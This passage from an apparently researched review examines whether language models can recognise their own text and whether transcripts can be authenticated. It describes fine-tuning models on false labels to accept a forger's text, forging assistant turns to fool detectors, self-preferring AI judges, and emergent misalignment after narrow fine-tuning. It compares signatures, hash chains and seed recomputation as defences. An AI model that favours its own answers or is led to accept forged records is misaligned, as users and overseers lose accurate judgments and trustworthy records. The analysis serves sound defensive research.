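A trained judge might favor its own answers because it recognizes them as its own, or because the training made it more sensitive to style in general. To distinguish these explanations, St. Amand and colleagues trained models on false labels. They trained GPT-OSS 20B to label text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with text by GPT-OSS 120B. They used the larger GPT-OSS because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller one's text from its own. If a judge favors whatever it labels as its own, it should favor the other model's answers after this training.

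GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, a bigger change than any in how it ranked its own answers after ordinary training. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher. The false claims also transferred to formats and subjects outside the training.

The training labels therefore determine which writer a model treats as itself. The procedure works even if the labels are false, so anyone who can fine-tune a model could teach it to accept a particular forger's writing as its own. An honest developer could accidentally cause a milder version of this problem by training a new model on labels left over from an older one, which would teach the new model to identify its predecessor's text as its own.

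The bias toward the claimed text has a simpler explanation that involves no belief about authorship. In every training example with two texts, GPT-OSS had to choose the one by Qwen. This could have taught it to favor Qwen's style whenever it compares texts, whatever the question. A useful control would train on the same pairs, with the same correct choices, but ask a neutral question, such as which text came from "source A". If the judge still came to favor Qwen's answers, the bias would not depend on the wording about authorship.

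### Effects on a model's character

Recognition training can also affect behavior unrelated to judging. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice. The researchers first used 2,000 pairs of news summaries to train GPT-4.1 and two open models to recognize their own summaries, then trained them on the bad examples.

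The recognition training reduced the resulting misbehavior in most cases and never made it much worse. Training on correct medical or financial advice reduced it less consistently and sometimes increased it. But when the researchers assigned the authorship labels at random, both open models behaved worse than after the bad examples alone. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the versions of GPT-4.1 trained on random labels, so the researchers could not measure those. The result is a good reason to check the labels before training a model on authorship, though random labels on any task might do similar damage.

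Fine-tuning on the bad examples also reduced self-recognition to about chance in all but one combination of model and data. A developer who relied on a trained check would therefore need to retest it after any further training. Tagade and colleagues did not measure self-preference, so it isn't known whether the models that gained this protection also became more biased judges.

### Checking or judging

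On this evidence, recognition training makes some models more biased toward text they identify as their own, and it helps only modestly with checking whether a model wrote a single assistant turn. For a company that uses a model to compare products or select training data, the added bias could easily outweigh this benefit.

The trade-off matters less if one version of the model can check transcripts and another can judge text. A LoRA correction is separate from the original parameters, so a provider could load it to check a transcript and remove it before the model judges anything. A calculation like that of Zhou and colleagues avoids the problem in the same way. But neither approach helps a model that has to notice a fabricated turn while it works. A coding agent, for example, constantly reviews programs it wrote earlier, so the same version checks the history and judges the code.

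A developer might instead train for recognition and then correct the model's bias toward its own text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this bias in Llama 3.1 8B as a judge of news summaries. They used three other models to decide when the judge's votes for itself were justified. Three of their four steering directions reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified ones. In the worst cases, the steered judge mostly voted for the other model. Direct preference optimization was more selective, correcting 49% of the unjustified votes while changing about 10% of the justified ones. The researchers did not test the judge's ability to recognize its own text, so a correction like this might also remove that ability.

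To test whether recognition and bias can be separated, researchers would need texts whose quality they can check, such as the multiple-choice answers that Mahbub and Feng used or programs with tests. They could train three copies of one model on the same pairs of texts. One copy would learn to say which text it wrote, and another would learn to give the same answers to the neutral question about "source A". A third would learn both to recognize its own text and to judge in favor of the correct text, whoever wrote it. The model's own text would be correct in half of the pairs, so the copies could not infer authorship from quality.

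The researchers would then run two tests on each copy and on the untrained model. The first would measure balanced accuracy on single assistant turns, with forgeries by models whose text was not in the training data. The second would use Roytburg and colleagues' control to measure how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers.

If the third copy recognized its own turns as well as the first and showed no more bias than the untrained model, recognition could be separated from bias, and developers could include judging practice in any recognition training. If its recognition fell whenever its bias did, the two probably rely on the same cues, and developers would need separate models for checking and judging. If the second copy favored its own wrong answers as much as the first did, the bias would come from practice in choosing a particular style, and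 a format in which the model never chooses between two texts might avoid it.

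## What recognition can and cannot prove about a record

A checker that could extract every clue a text contains about who wrote it, whether through better training or by reading the model's probabilities, would catch many fabricated turns that today's models miss. It still couldn't authenticate a transcript, because some fabricated turns contain no such clues and some genuine records look as if the model didn't write them.

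### A forger who uses the same model

Someone who can call a model can send it the transcript that led to a real reply, with the same settings, and get a different reply. If they replace the original with the new reply in the record, that turn is fabricated, because the model did not generate it in that conversation. But both replies are sampled from the same probability distribution, so the divergence between the two sources is zero, and the text gives no evidence of which source it came from, however long the turn is.

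No test of a reply's text, whether a calculation or a question to the model, can tell this forger's replies from genuine ones better than chance, because both come from the same distribution. A test that flags 5% of genuine replies will also flag 5% of the forger's, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%.

A forger usually wants a particular answer, though, and the model may rarely give it. Suppose a model would approve a certain refund in 1 of every 1,000 replies. A forger who keeps requesting replies will get an approval in the model's own words after about 1,000 tries. This selection leaves some evidence. If P is the share of the model's replies that would suit the forger, the log-likelihood ratio against a suitable reply is at most log(1/P), however long the reply is. Here that is 6.9 nats. A checker gets that much only if it knows what the forger wanted, and it would count the same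 evidence against a genuine reply that approves the refund.

Most forgeries are less perfect than this. Wang and colleagues produced their insertions using instructions that changed the model's probabilities, so the text should contain some trace of those instructions. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 detected only 9% of the whole past turns they inserted. Detection fell further when the inserted text imitated the model's style.

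Cryptographers try to design checks that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about them except the key. Recognition has no key and relies entirely on the model and the transcript, and a forger may have access to both.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar limit in methods that verify a provider's work by recording numbers from the model's activations. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the advertised model over it, and record numbers that pass the check. They therefore say that passing the check proves "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity". Recognition is weaker evidence, since it estimates only how plausible it is that the model would write such a text.

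### Turns that move, repeat or disappear

Moving a turn doesn't change who wrote it. If an intruder moved the model's genuine reply "Yes, delete them" below a different question, even a perfect judge of authorship would accept it.

Checking whether a reply fits the conversation around it can help detect a reply that has been moved. Llama's verdicts in the patching experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey depended on such a match, so a reply about haggis would stand out below a question about hockey. But "Yes, delete them" fits almost any question about deleting something. The check is also a poor test of authorship, because it would reject the model's own turn if it were misplaced and accept someone else's if it fit.

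If an assistant that handles payments writes "I have sent the payment" once and someone copies that exchange further down the transcript, both copies contain the assistant's exact words, and an accountant may count two payments.

A deleted turn leaves no text to examine. Suppose the assistant first wrote "I could not confirm this customer's identity" and later wrote "The refund form is ready." If someone deletes the first message, the transcript gives a very different impression, even though the model wrote every assistant turn that remains. A reader might notice the gap if the user's next message answers something that is no longer there. Often the user's message gives no such clue, and the only evidence of the deletion is outside the transcript.

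### One changed word

Removing "not" from "I have not checked this customer's identity" reverses its meaning but barely changes its style, so a statistical test has very little evidence of the edit.

For example, suppose a model always chooses among four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, as in the earlier example of the one-sided score. The score of a genuine 300-token reply has a standard deviation of about 14 bits. If someone replaces one token with a word the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, this adds about 8 bits to the score. That is just over half a standard deviation, so the change is within ordinary variation.

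A program that instead flags the most surprising individual words will sometimes flag genuine text, because models give some probability to thousands of unlikely words, and long replies occasionally contain them. It may also miss the most harmful substitutions, since these may be unsurprising. For example, "approved" and "refused" are both natural words in a message about a refund.

The shortest insertions Wang and colleagues tested were openings of about 25 words, so their results don't cover edits this small. When researchers paraphrased a single sentence in the earlier tests on hidden reasoning, neither model beat chance. A message authentication code would catch any of these edits.

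### Honest records that look foreign

Companies replace their models every few months, so a new model can take over a conversation partway through and have to judge its predecessor's turns. For this purpose, the updated model counts as a different model. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's comparison of five models, every model was less certain when reading another model's answers than when reading its own, by an amount that depended on the pair.

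A model can also mistake another model's text for its own. Wang and colleagues excluded transcripts by other Claude models when they tested a Claude model, because they considered text from the same family nearly identical. A new version that claims an old turn as its own may therefore be recognizing only the family's style. That would help it accept genuine records from earlier versions, but it would be just as likely to accept a forgery written with any other model in the family.

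The same model can write differently under different conditions. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's software from picking the likeliest tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. Those replies are authentic, but a model that reads one could reasonably deny having written it. An open model's output can also vary with the outside company that serves it. When evaluators compared providers of Kimi K2, an open model by Moonshot AI, the tool calls from some providers were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

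Developers also change transcripts on purpose. When a conversation gets too long, a program may replace its early turns with a summary, often written by a different model or under a different prompt. If a checker flags this summary as text the model didn't write in those turns, the flag is correct, but nobody has forged anything. Telling an authorized summary from a malicious one requires knowing who was allowed to change the record, and writing style doesn't show that.

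### What silence and a flag are worth

How much a check reveals also depends on how common fabrication is. Let π be the probability, before the check, that a turn is a fabrication. Let t be the detector's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a turn is a fabrication after the detector stays silent is

π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)],

and after the detector flags it,

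πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 turns are fabricated and the detector has no false positives. If it catches 9% of fabrications, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with whole past turns, it flags 9 turns and leaves 991 unflagged, 91 of which are fabricated. The probability that an unflagged turn is fabricated is therefore 9.2%, only slightly below the initial 10%. If the detector catches 35%, that model's rate for inserted openings, the probability falls to 6.7%. The detector would have to catch about 91% of fabrications to lower it to 1%. If it never catches a particular forger's imitations, the probability stays at 10%.

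If a detector never flags a genuine transcript, then a flag proves that the transcript isn't genuine. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged no genuine transcripts in this experiment, but a limited number of trials can't show that its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n genuine transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so rates up to roughly 3/n remain plausible.

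If Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 one untouched transcript for each of its 652 questions, the false positive rate could be as high as 3/652, or 0.46%. The table shows how that rate would affect the value of a flag.

| Fabrications before the check | Detector catches | Chance of fabrication after silence | After a flag, if f is 0 | After a flag, if f is 0.46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 9.2% | 100% | 68% |
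| 1 in 10 | 35% | 6.7% | 100% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.091% | 100% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.065% | 100% | 7.1% |

The third row is probably closest to a large product where tampering is rare. In a million turns, the detector would catch 90 of the 1,000 fabrications and could raise about 4,600 false alarms. The true false positive rate may be much lower, so the probability that a flagged turn is fabricated could be anywhere from 1.9% to 100%. To show that a flag is more likely to be right than wrong at this level of tampering, researchers would need to run the detector on about 33,000 genuine transcripts without a false alarm.

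Those transcripts would also have to resemble the records people want to check. The 652 questions concerned only harmless preferences. On programming work, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful transcripts, so a clean result on one kind of text is weak evidence about another.

### Checks that use a key

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a keyed check on an agent's memory, the notes it saves for later use. Every legitimate note carries a message authentication code. Software outside the model verifies the code before the note enters the model's input, and discards any note whose code is missing or incorrect. A forged note never reaches the model, so it doesn't matter how well the model spots forgeries. But the check protects only the notes. An attacker can present the same false information as tool output, so software has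 to check every untrusted source.

A chat history needs more than a tag on each message, because users legitimately edit prompts, request new replies and delete conversations. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a signed record that allows for these changes. For each question and answer, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The calculation includes the previous exchange's hash, so if someone alters, moves or removes an exchange in the middle, the later hashes no longer match.

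A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that someone has cut off its end, because the remaining links are still valid. The system therefore combines the last hash of every chain into one fingerprint for the account, which the user and the provider both sign. When a user requests a new reply, the system starts a new branch and keeps the old reply. Someone who requested 1,000 replies to get the one they wanted would leave the other 999 in the signed record. Deleting a conversation leaves a signed marker of the deletion.

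The system seems to add little time or storage. In a prototype, the cryptographic steps took from less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. Xing and colleagues did not deploy the system on a commercial chat service, where the harder part might be getting providers and users to manage the keys.

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key approved the text. A dishonest provider could sign a reply that a cheaper model wrote, and an intruder who steals the key can sign anything. *MemLineage* (2026), another design for signed agent memory, explicitly assumes that the program running the agent keeps the keys safe. That program holds separate keys for the user, the agent and any other tool or agent allowed to write to memory. Separate keys help with authorized summaries, because the program that writes a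 summary can sign it with its own key.

Neither a signature nor recognition can prove that a turn is true. The model may really have written "I have checked this customer's identity and approved the refund" without checking anything. To find out, someone would need the records of the identity check.

### Recomputing a reply from its seed

A verifier who has the stored random seed can detect a forgery generated by the same model, which no statistical test could do. Karvonen and colleagues used the seed to repeat a model's sampling, and more than 98% of the tokens matched.

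Their method works with a common way of sampling. The model gives every candidate token i a raw score ℓᵢ. The software multiplies a random number gᵢ by the temperature T, adds the result to the score, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines all the random numbers, so a checker with the same model and seed can calculate the totals again. For a recorded token x, the checker computes

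δ = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₓ + T·gₓ).

If the recorded token had the highest total, δ is zero. Suppose the temperature is 1 and two candidates have scores of 2.0 and 1.0. If their random numbers are 0.5 and 2.1, their totals are 2.5 and 3.1, and the software should have picked the second token. If the record contains the first token instead, δ is 0.6, the difference between the two totals.

A forger who uses the same model without the original seed gets different random numbers. With token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, two independent draws agree only 34% of the time, and the chance that 20 in a row agree is about one in 2 billion. Real text is often more predictable, so chance agreement is more common. When Karvonen and colleagues tested outputs with the wrong seed, as this forger's would be, they needed 100 to 500 tokens for reliable detection. At temperature 0 the seed has no effect,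 but the forger also can't get a different reply by asking again, apart from rounding differences.

The researchers cite a test in which the same software ran the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and produced 80 different outputs. A checker therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, which makes a single changed word hard to prove. The researchers note that one token rarely provides enough evidence. The checker also needs the original model and similar software. Their method could distinguish a model from a compressed version within 300 tokens, so a genuine record could fail the check if the provider later kept only the compressed version.

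The seed needs protection too. If a forger can replace it, the forger can try different seeds until one produces the desired reply. A provider that protects its seeds could just as easily protect a hash of each reply, which detects every edit without rerunning the model. Recomputation is more useful when the provider is under suspicion. If the provider has to commit to a seed before it sees the request, an outsider with a copy of the model can test whether the reply came from that model.

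Companies that don't share their models could in principle provide the same assurance with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the model. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate from the developers of TOPLOC, another verification method, that one existing system would need 23 days of preparation and then about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply by a small Llama model.

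The table compares the three methods for the case where each signature covers the conversation and the turn's position, and the forger cannot change the stored seeds.

| Test of the record | Recognition | Keyed signature | Recomputation from a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Estimates whether the model would write this | Shows that a key holder approved it | Shows that the model and seed lead to this text |
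| Same model used as forger | Cannot detect it | Detects it without the key | Detects it if the reply is long and varied enough |
| One changed word | Little evidence | Detects it | Uncertain |
| Moved or repeated turn | Detects it only if it fits badly | Detects it | Usually detects it, since the context has changed |
| Deleted turn | Nothing to examine | Detects it if the signed record includes the latest turn | Detects it only if a log lists the seeds used |
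| Model replaced since | May reject honest turns | Unaffected | Needs the old model |
| Nothing stored at the time | Still possible | Impossible | Impossible |

### Where recognition is useful

The last row is the best case for recognition. Nobody can add a trustworthy signature to a conversation from two years ago. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs submitted full chat records of this kind to support claims that a chatbot had contributed to harm. Xing and colleagues point out that authenticating such records depends on seized devices, admissions and trust in the company's logs. If someone disputes an unsigned transcript and those sources are missing, the wording may be the only evidence left. An investigator can question the model about it without the provider's help, as long as the model is still available.

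Many forgers will also be careless, and may type a reply by hand, copy one from an unrelated chat or leave traces of their editing. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a past turn, it mentioned an unfamiliar voice in 69% of cases and claims it wouldn't make in 44%. It rejected one inserted answer about snacks because it has no sense of taste, and another partly because spaces were missing after punctuation. These reasons can help an investigator decide where to look, but they need checking, because a genuine reply can also imply senses the model lacks. In one, the same model recommended ceramic mugs partly for how they feel in the hands.

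A weak detector becomes more useful when one person has forged many turns. If it has an independent 9% chance of catching each forgery, its chance of catching at least one of m forgeries is 1 − 0.91ᵐ, or about 91% for 25 forgeries. One confirmed fabrication is a good reason to examine the rest of the records by other means. But the investigator needs to know the false positive rate, because at the 0.46% limit, 1,000 genuine turns could produce about five false alarms.

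Statistical checks can also detect a problem that signature checks miss. If a provider signs replies from a cheaper model than the one it advertises, every signature will still be valid. Karvonen and colleagues found that average surprise, which requires no seed, could still reveal compressed models and major sampling errors, though for some changes it needed 5 to 10 times as much text. A provider can defeat this check by adjusting the temperature until the average matches, so it works best against faults that nobody is trying to hide.
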